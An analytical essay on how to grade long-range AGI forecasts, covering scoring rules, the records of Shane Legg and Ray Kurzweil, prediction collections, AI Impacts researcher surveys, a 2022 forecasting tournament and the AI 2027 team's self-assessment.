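The total log score is also the same however the grader divides the period. A 50% chance of AGI within ten years is equivalent to a 6.7% chance in each year that begins without it. If AGI doesn't arrive, the ten yearly log scores add up to −0.69, the same as the score for the decade as a single question. The ten Brier scores add up to only 0.045, compared with 0.25 for the decade, so a grader who added up Brier scores could change the result by dividing the period into more questions.

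Under both rules, pessimists still have an advantage until the event happens, so any ranking before then is provisional. Someone who said AGI would never arrive gave a 100% probability to its absence, so she stays ahead of both forecasters until it arrives, when her log score becomes infinitely bad.

### Many forecasters and one event

If ten forecasters each gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2020, each forecast implied a 50% chance that all ten would be wrong together, because they were forecasting the same event. Multiplying their probabilities to get a 1 in 1,024 chance would be right if they had forecast ten unrelated events. Ten sceptics who each said 10% gave a 90% chance to what happened, which is 1.8 times the 50% the first group gave it. The ratio would be the same with one person in each group.

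Forecasts for different decades are not fully independent either. Simon and Minsky gave different dates, but a single mistake about how hard AGI is could have made both too early. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. A long list of missed AGI dates is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be.

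### Shane Legg's forecast

Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, has published an unusually complete forecast and kept to it for a long time. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he wrote that he had been predicting for ten years that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025, and he gave a probability distribution for the first time.

| Stated | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
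| December 2009 | "Roughly human level AGI" | Most likely about 2025; mean 2028; 90% between 2018 and 2036 |
| 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| December 2025 | "Minimal AGI" | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | "Full AGI" | Three to six years after minimal AGI |

The figures for 2011 come from an interview about the risks of AI. The interviewer asked Legg to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress, and that condition has held, because progress in AI did not halt. The question's wording is more sensible than that of a note to it, which phrased the condition as no wars and no disasters. Read literally, the note would make the forecast untested, since the world has had a pandemic and several wars.

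AGIRecord's *Shane Legg*, an entry on a website that tracks AGI forecasts, gives 2018 as his predicted date and marks the forecast incorrect because the year passed without human-level AI. But Legg gave AGI only a 10% chance by 2018. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 10% dates were scored this way, about nine in ten would be marked wrong. The entry also quotes Legg as putting his most likely date around 2025, which would mean 2018 was not his prediction, but the quote is not among his answers in the interview the entry cites.

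A fairer test compares Legg with someone who disagreed with him. He has described his distribution as log-normal, a skewed curve with a long tail of late dates. If a log-normal curve starts in 2010 and has his mode and mean, the narrowest range containing 90% of its probability runs from about 2018 to 2037. That is close to the range he gave, so the curve is probably a good reconstruction of his forecast. An imaginary sceptic in 2009 spreads her forecast evenly over the next hundred years, at 1% a year.

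| Result | Probability from Legg's curve | Probability from the sceptic | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI by the end of 2018 | 97% | 91% | Legg, by 1.06 |
| No AGI by the end of 2026 | 50% | 83% | The sceptic, by 1.7 |
| AGI arrives during 2026 | 7% | 1% | Legg, by 7 |

So the passing of 2018, which AGIRecord counts against Legg, slightly favoured him over this sceptic. The absence of AGI by the end of 2026 favours the sceptic, but only by a factor of 1.7. If the people who announced AGI in 2026 are right, Legg's forecast scores much better than the sceptic's. In 2009 Legg predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had happened when it did, so it is especially important to decide what counts as AGI before scoring him.

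Legg has since clarified his target. In an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies. He proposed a test for progress in which a system must pass a broad set of typical human tasks, and teams with full access to it must then fail to find a weak point after months of searching.

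Whether Legg's date has moved depends on which of these targets he meant in 2009. If by "roughly human level" he meant minimal AGI, his date has stayed at about 2028 for sixteen years, but if he meant full AGI, it has slipped to between 2031 and 2034. Frontier Voices, a website with AI-generated profiles, states that in 2009 he gave "minimal AGI" a 50% chance by 2028, but his post did not use that term, and 2028 was the mean of his forecast. Legg told TIME that he had first made the 2028 prediction more than two decades earlier, but his 2009 post gives 2025 as the date he had been using since about 1999.

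If Legg had learned only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the median of his 2009 curve would have moved from about 2027 to about 2031. He kept his date, so he must have either seen evidence that offset the wait or lowered his standard for what counts as AGI. Aigazine reports that he repeated the 50% figure in an online exchange while looking for a senior economist to study the economy after AGI, which suggests that he takes the date seriously.

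Legg also made predictions whose deadlines have passed. In 2009 he expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10^18 calculations per second by 2020. The fastest in 2020 reached a little under half that speed on the standard test, and another machine exceeded 10^18 in 2022. At the end of 2011 he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It could hold a conversation, caption images and control a robot arm, but it did not process sound. Both predictions were roughly right about the technology and at least two years early. Legg attached no probability to either, so they cannot be given a Brier or log score.

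In the comments under the 2009 post, the researcher Carl Shulman asked why other well-informed people disagreed so strongly if Legg could be 90% sure of an eighteen-year range. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI had similar estimates, but admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias".

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil has long expected human-level AI by 2029, but his predictions on other subjects are easier to grade. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the chapter on 2009 into 172 predictions and recruited nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Malo Bourgon separately organised a second group. In a later project, 34 volunteers rated 105 statements about 2019.

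| Year described | Grader | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 94% or 86% | The rest, with caveats |
| 2009 | Nine individual volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | A second group, recruited through the website Youtopia | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil's two figures come from different counts, 102 correct out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that more than half of the ratings for his 2019 predictions were plainly "false". Predictions about virtual reality lowered his score the most. Five of them, on things like three-dimensional phone calls and convincing artificial touch, were judged false by every volunteer who rated them.

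Kurzweil and his graders disagree partly because they divided his text into predictions differently. He predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's project counted this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. The second was so easy that it arguably deserved no credit. Splitting can also hurt a forecaster. If four statements depend on one technology that never appears, a grader who counts them separately will record four misses, where Kurzweil might count one.

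Vague wording also explains some of the difference between Kurzweil's score for himself and the volunteers' scores. Kurzweil seems to have called a technology "common" once people could buy it, while a volunteer might expect to see it everywhere. He also counted 12 predictions that came true a year or two late among his 127 successes. The volunteers may have made mistakes too, such as not knowing that a product already existed. A critic who applied a strict standard to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions scored him at 7%.

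Kurzweil had a stake in the result. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* says several ventures depended on the credibility of his vision, including Singularity University, which he co-founded and which charged executives $15,000 for a nine-day course. The volunteers had less to gain, and even the more generous group gave him less than half the score he gave himself. Their grades are more believable than his, but they are rough, since the two groups differed by 12 points.

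A prediction can come true for the wrong reason. Kurzweil expected most teaching and most meetings to take place remotely by 2019. Both statements were false that year and became true for a time in 2020 because of the pandemic.

These results are only weak evidence about Kurzweil's date for AGI. Many of the 172 predictions assumed the same growth in computing power, so together they amount to far fewer than 172 independent tests. One reader of Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software, which would be mildly encouraging for his AGI forecast. The volunteers' overall percentages cannot confirm this because they are not broken down by subject.

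### Whether anyone can grade long-range forecasts

Kurzweil at least wrote down what he expected and when. Muehlhauser looked for larger collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new study of them, but concluded that they could teach him little. Many were too vague. A 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Legg made a similarly vague forecast in his 2009 post, predicting that new generative models would "essentially fill the role of cortex" in an AGI within about ten years. Large language models appeared in that period, but nobody can say whether they fill that role.

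Precise forecasts are also hard to score, because the grader still has to choose a margin of error. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was only 3% too high, but the rise it implied was about a quarter too large.

Most of the forecasters Muehlhauser studied gave no probabilities, so a grader can count their hits but not score them properly. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, a famous 1967 book of forecasts, got about 45% right. Muehlhauser reads its authors as having been 90–95% confident. At 90%, their average Brier score would be

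0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45

which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by saying 50% every time. If they had meant "about as likely as not", the same 45% would show good calibration.

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky draws a more hopeful conclusion from similar numbers. He commissioned a 2022 study of three science-fiction writers. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for accurate predictions. The researchers collected about a third of the writers' non-fiction and graded the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

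| Writer | All predictions | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 44% correct | 10 of 21 |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 47% correct | 14 of 24 |
| Robert Heinlein | 32% correct | 1 of 17 |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents on their phone screens, and that only unmanned ships would have reached Mars. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thinks that people who put so little work into predicting and still got nearly half right, excluding ambiguous cases, were doing reasonably well, and that careful modern forecasts of AI deserve more trust than theirs.

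He admits that he had no benchmark for "fine". He also had a reason to hope that long-range forecasts are useful, because he argues in his own work that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. The study is also better evidence of what the writers expected than of when they expected it, and the main dispute about AGI is over the date. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so the researchers used the writer's average horizon instead.

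The critic who scored Kurzweil at 7% reached a much harsher verdict on futurists in general. Starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, the critic found that none had a good record and that the three with enough clear predictions to grade scored between 3% and 10%. The futurists tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to every subject, and seldom studied their own mistakes. People with deep knowledge of a field did better, but the critic had picked those examples from memory, so they may have the same selection problem as a list of famous failures. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions, which shows that a hit rate means little without some measure of how difficult the predictions were.

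Karnofsky separates the claim that past forecasters were overconfident from the claim that they could not foresee anything interesting. Critics often merge the two. There is good evidence for the first, but the second is doubtful, because surprising predictions that came true 45% of the time would be valuable to a reader who knew that rate. A confident AGI forecaster may therefore still have useful information, but a reader should widen the forecaster's range of dates.

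The political scientist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by asking experts for probabilities on questions with fixed answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same. This let him compare their forecasts with random guessing. Muehlhauser found that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance over five years, but by less than he had assumed. People often cite Tetlock's work for the stronger claim that expert forecasts are no better than chance after five years. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than other experts at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. So some long-range forecasting works, but these questions were about slow changes in world politics, not about inventing something new.

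Sarma and colleagues point out that no AGI forecast has resolved yet, and that even the arrival of AGI would be of limited help in grading forecasters. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and a single event cannot show that. Graders will always have to rely partly on forecasts of other things, such as next year's test results, or on whether AI is advancing at the pace a forecaster expected. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who are well calibrated on short-term, precise questions may not be on long-term, vague ones. Someone who predicts next year's scores accurately has shown that she understands how fast current methods are improving. But her date for AGI may depend on whether those methods stop working before AGI is reached, and next year's scores might not test that.

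## What collections of predictions and expert surveys show

Finding out whether forecasters share a habit requires a large collection of forecasts, rather than scores for individuals such as Legg and Kurzweil. The best-known analysis of such a collection contained a clerical error that nobody corrected for about four years.

### The 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used the collection that included Kurzweil's side of the Turing test bet but not Kapor's. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled it for the Singularity Institute, now MIRI. It contained 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

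The statements took many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the middle, so Good's 1959 range of roughly 1972 to 1989 would become 1980. If someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a group he used the median answer. If someone dated only a partial AI or only a superhuman one, he kept that date unadjusted. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgement, because they mean a wait of 15 years if read as a range and 30 if read as a deadline.

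Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular claims. One is that researchers expect AI to arrive just before they die, in time to save them. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and 12 of those placed AI's arrival within five years of the predictor's expected death. About nine would do so if the predicted dates were spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after, so the data give the law little support.

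The other claim is that forecasters always put AI 15 to 25 years away, soon enough to make their work seem relevant but too late for a failed prediction to embarrass them. The data support this claim better than the first. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, more than chose any other range. Armstrong and Sotala called the share among experts "weak evidence" of a preference for this range. "Always" is an exaggeration, since nearly two thirds of the predictions fell outside it.

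Armstrong and Sotala also looked at 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. These had put AGI about as many years away as the other predictions did, so they thought recent forecasts might suffer from the same errors. But AGI had not arrived by 2012, so all 15 had failed, regardless of the reasoning behind them. Similar timeframes are poor evidence that forecasters in different decades reasoned in the same way.

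One person can also produce the pattern without making any obvious mistake. Muehlhauser found that in 1962 Good guessed 1978, and in 1970 he guessed about 1994, give or take ten years. The first date was 16 years away and the second was 24. Under the unknown-rate model, a forecaster with a median wait of 16 years who then sees eight years pass without success should have a median wait of 24, so Good's revision matches the model. The match may be luck, since he described the machine a little differently each time.

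### The column that did not mean "expert"

The most striking result in the 2012 analysis was that experts and non-experts gave almost identical dates, which implied that expertise did not help on this question. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the data did not record who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a date, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". "Expert authority" apparently meant either that an expert had relied on intuition or that somebody else had relied on experts. It applied to 62 predictions, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala gave for experts, and they counted the remaining 33 as non-expert predictions. Both men accepted the correction.

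The two groups were therefore badly mixed. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on AGI, were counted as non-experts, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article that Minsky denounced, was counted as an expert. Kurzweil, Good and three others had entries in both groups, which would make the groups look alike whatever experts believed. These errors leave no support for the finding that experts and non-experts are indistinguishable, but they don't show that experts predict any better.

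Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by occupation. The first two columns of figures below are his. For comparison, the last column shows what the figures would be if each group's predicted waits followed an exponential distribution with the same share beyond 75 years as in his data.

| Group | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away | 10–25 years on the smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|
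| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 28% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 22% |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 12% |
| All | 36% | 22% | 21% |

AGI researchers and futurists named dates 10 to 25 years away about twice as often as the curve predicts. Other AI researchers did so only slightly more often than it predicts. The old joke therefore fits AGI researchers and futurists better than the AI field as a whole.

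Even that conclusion depends on very few statements. Armstrong's percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 statements. If those were the sizes, the AGI researchers' 54% is seven statements out of 13, compared with about four predicted by the curve. Some people may also have made more than one of the statements, as Good did.

### How common the early optimism was

Published predictions come from people who chose to make them, so the 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, which the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported a year later, is more informative than its size suggests. Of those surveyed, 27% expected adult human-level AI within twenty years, 32% expected it in twenty to fifty years, and 42% expected it to take more than fifty (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). The median answer was therefore between 1992 and 2022, well after Simon's deadline of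 1980 or 1985.

Michie's respondents gave no probabilities, so nobody can score their predictions properly. They also answered in 1972, after sixteen years of AI research, and some may have been more hopeful in 1960. Muehlhauser knew of no similar survey until 2005, so for more than thirty years the record consists almost entirely of predictions that people volunteered.

In his own 2016 review, he tried to establish how widespread the optimism had been. His impression was that excitement peaked between 1956 and 1973. Some of the first AI researchers, though not all, thought a couple of decades might be enough to build human-level AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in ten years. Danny Hillis visited MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974 and remembered it as growing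 explosively, but by the time he joined as a graduate student the problems "were looking more difficult". Such recollections are useful, but people writing years later know what happened and may exaggerate the contrast between the early optimism and what followed.

Muehlhauser also thinks that the second boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems that companies could use at once. By 1986, one such system, which configured computer orders, was saving Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. His account weakens a common argument against present-day forecasts, that AI researchers have repeatedly promised human-level machines and have always been wrong. He thinks many of the field's leaders made that mistake in one period, learned from it, and mostly stopped talking about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect.

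The later predictions also don't add much independent evidence. About 70% of the individual forecasts in the collection Muehlhauser examined came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the fourth round of a survey, begun in 2016, of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The dates below are forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), or the automation of every occupation, will have a 50% chance of being feasible.

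| Round | Respondents | HLMI | Wait for HLMI | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the dates for the first three rounds. The dates for the fourth come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 round. AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026, 21 months after asking the questions, so the newest figure in the table describes what researchers thought before the progress of 2025 and 2026.

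The survey results do not fit the claim that experts always place AGI 15 to 25 years away. The expected wait was far longer in 2016 and 2022, fell within that range in 2023, and was near its lower end by late 2024. If experts had merely been repeating a comfortable number, the wait would have stayed the same and the predicted date would have moved later. Instead, the date moved 19 years earlier in eight years.

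The 50% date also differs from the middle respondent's answer. Grace and colleagues took three points from each person, such as the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, fitted a smooth curve to them and averaged all the curves. Suppose three people give HLMI chances of 60%, 50% and 5% by 2040, and 75%, 65% and 10% by 2050. The middle person's 50% date is 2040. But the average chance is 38% by 2040 and reaches 50% in 2050, so the third person's scepticism makes the group's date ten years later than the middle person's. Both methods are valid, but anyone comparing two surveys should check that they used the same one.

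### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of two question formats. Half gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The others estimated its chance of being reached within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The table shows how far away respondents in 2023 thought human-level performance was, by question format.

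| Method | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| HLMI, respondents name the years | 17 |
| HLMI, respondents name the probabilities | 34 |
| HLMI, both versions combined | 24 |
| Automation of all occupations, both versions combined | 93 |

Grace and colleagues also took a less direct approach, asking respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same speed, the median area would reach that level in 19 years.

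The first two rows concern the same event, and respondents were randomly assigned a version of the question. The two groups were similar, but their dates were 17 years apart because one filled in years and the other filled in percentages. Percentages also produced the later date in 2016 and 2022. The years printed in the question may influence what people consider soon.

The gap between HLMI and the automation of all occupations is stranger. In all four rounds, the predicted dates for the two were more than fifty years apart. But a job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job too, or be close to it. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to economic deployment, which does not fit the wording of the questions, because both included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

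Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but the two questions differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before dating the automation of all occupations, respondents had to date four particular ones (truck driver, surgeon, shop salesperson and AI researcher) and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Picturing such a difficult case may have made them notice obstacles that the general question about "every task" did not bring to mind. By contrast, the students underestimated how long their theses would take because they pictured only a plan that went smoothly.

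The distant dates also depend on the fitted curves. Respondents who had to give probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years from 2023 gave none for any year after 2073. If a respondent's answers for full automation were all below 50%, the date at which they reach 50% comes from extending the curve past 2073. The figure of 2116 should therefore carry less weight than such a precise year suggests.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a single year. Its example for automating all tasks or occupations is a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A 55-year range is less convenient for a headline, but it makes the uncertainty clear to readers.

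### Whether the respondents were typical

About 17% of the researchers invited in 2022 replied, and 15% in 2023. For the fourth round, according to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Rates this low are normal for very large surveys, but they could distort the results if people who predict early dates are more likely to reply.

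Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by paying participants and revealing little about the subject beforehand. They also checked whether enthusiasts had been more likely to respond. In 2023 only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Even if all of them gave the earliest dates in the sample, dropping them would move the median only to the 54th percentile of the full sample. The 2023 survey also added four publication venues, but researchers from the two original venues had very similar opinions to the full sample, so the change of sample is unlikely to explain why the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier.

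None of this corrects for the sceptics who chose another field and were never invited, and whose answers would have made the dates later. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, as Portfolio notes, because the companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its addresses. If those researchers share the views of their companies' heads, including more of them would have made the dates earlier, and nobody knows which omission has the larger effect.

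### Forecasts for single tasks

The surveys also contain forecasts that people can check sooner. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks, including folding laundry, coding a payment-processing website and writing a song that passes for a famous singer's. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Respondents made about 250 estimates for each task and gave all but six at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

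The largest apparent error concerns mathematics. VentureBeat listed waits of 22 years for proving theorems that top journals would publish and 27 years for solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each. In November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude's help. If the proof holds up and counts as AI's work, both milestones arrived after about three years, roughly two decades ahead of the respondents' dates. The respondents had also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before either milestone.

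A forecaster with a median wait of 27 years, and the same chance of success every year, gives a 7% chance of success within the first three years. A success that early would be surprising but consistent with the forecast. It would count as one surprise, even though it would settle two questions, because one proof would satisfy both.

Comparing surveys can make the older task forecasts look too early even when they were right. Of the 18 tasks on the 2016 list, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, but AI Impacts kept every task on the list, even those AI could arguably do already. Someone who answers in 2022 cannot give 2020 as the date, so a task that people in 2016 expected by 2020 will get a later date even if AI mastered it on time. To find out how accurate the 2016 forecasts were, a grader would have to decide for each task whether and when AI became able to do it.

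The result for mathematics agrees with what Todd found for other recent forecasts, and there was a hint of it in the 2023 survey. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait for HLMI fell by more than a third. If respondents had shortened all their waits in proportion, the expected date for a task ten years away would have moved nearly three years earlier. The dates for the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers had changed their minds about the distant goal far more than about the steps towards it.

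### Detecting bias before AGI arrives

The experiment with years and percentages shows that at least one version of the question biases people's dates, which would be true even if AGI never came. It can't show which version is more accurate, because that depends on when HLMI arrives. People who named years put it at about 2040, and people who gave percentages put it at about 2057.

Background also seems to matter. In the first three rounds, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. Both groups publish at the same venues, so a difference in technical knowledge is not the obvious explanation. Disagreement on this scale also means that most individual answers must be far from the truth. The average could still be good if errors in both directions cancel out, but averaging does not remove an error that everybody shares.

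In 2023, AI researchers gave a later date than two of the outside forecasts that Grace and colleagues list. The researchers' date was 2047, while Metaculus had a median of 2039 and Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, had 2043. If optimism about dates had drawn people into AI research and outsiders were neutral, one would expect the researchers' date to be earlier. However, the researchers were forecasting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a more demanding target, and the outside forecasters may be just as self-selected. The researchers' HLMI date also looks very early compared with their own answer about occupations.

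The surveys also cannot show how much of the 19-year shift came from people changing their minds, because AI Impacts invites people based on recent publications, which leaves out those who have stopped publishing. AI Impacts could find out by inviting the 352 respondents from 2016 to answer again, including those who have left AI.

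## How forecasts that have come due have fared

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 169 people finished recording their forecasts about AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and several other subjects for the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on one of the subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people with very good forecasting records. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process meant to encourage participants to predict accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

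### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could grade 38 of the 172 questions. AI systems did better than the participants had expected on four measures of AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
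| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results had been independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they are far from independent, because all four depended on better language models.

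Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

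The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. If optimists are more likely to enter a field, we should expect its experts to be more hopeful than outsiders, but we can't infer from this which group will be right. Automatically moving the AI experts' forecasts towards the superforecasters' would have made them less accurate.

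Across all the graded questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Individual participants, however, failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works well on such questions, but it would have forecast AI test scores very badly.

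Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Even the median did not clearly beat extrapolating the trend.

The institute also hoped to learn whose views on the distant future to trust. If the most accurate forecasters had been much more or much less worried about human extinction than the rest, that would have been a reason to lean towards their view. The institute found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the risks up to 2100. This fits Sarma and colleagues' warning about judging long-term forecasts by short-term ones. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, so the test was also unlikely to detect expertise specific to AI.

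More questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by a factor of 9, but otherwise it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1. The institute also planned to survey a panel of experts repeatedly about AI progress, which could show whether they learn from errors like those of 2022.

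### How the AI 2027 team graded itself

AI 2027 describes faster AI progress than the tournament's median participant expected. The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in April 2025. In it, a fictional company's AI systems automate coding in early 2027, speed up AI research and improve themselves into superintelligence within about a year.

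Not everyone on the team had 2027 as their median date. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, one of the authors, said that 2027 was about Kokotajlo's median when they started writing in early 2024. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved later, though the team still thought 2027 was close to the single most likely year. Lifland added that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. Anyone who reads a detailed scenario as a forecast should therefore check when its authors chose the dates.

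Early in 2026 the team compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means the world is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had a company reaching a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so by a simple calculation the pace was about a third.

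| Measure | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put AI progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, but that figure depends on the averaging method. The team sorted its 15 numerical predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as predicted.

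A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose that the seven predictions about computing power all have a pace of 1, and that the other eight fall into four categories and all have a pace of 0.5. The average over predictions is

(7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 15 ≈ 0.73

and the average over the five categories is

(1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.6

The team preferred to average categories because it was more sure of how much computing power companies would have than of what AI would be able to do with it. This reason is sensible, and the choice is unlikely to be self-serving because it made the scenario look less accurate.

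At 65% of the scenario's pace, events due at the start of 2027 would be delayed by only about 11 months, to December 2027, because the 21 months from April 2025 would stretch to about 32. The team calculated that the scenario's year of explosive progress would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, it moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

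### The limits of grading oneself

The hardest prediction to grade was about time horizons. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. The forecasting team found that, at an 80% success rate, this length had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in its April 2025 model. But the graph it had shown readers contained an error, and growth was only 0.66 times the pace shown there. The team disclosed both figures. The same METR data could therefore support calling the prediction accurate or saying progress was a third slower than predicted, depending on whether the model or the graph is used as the baseline.

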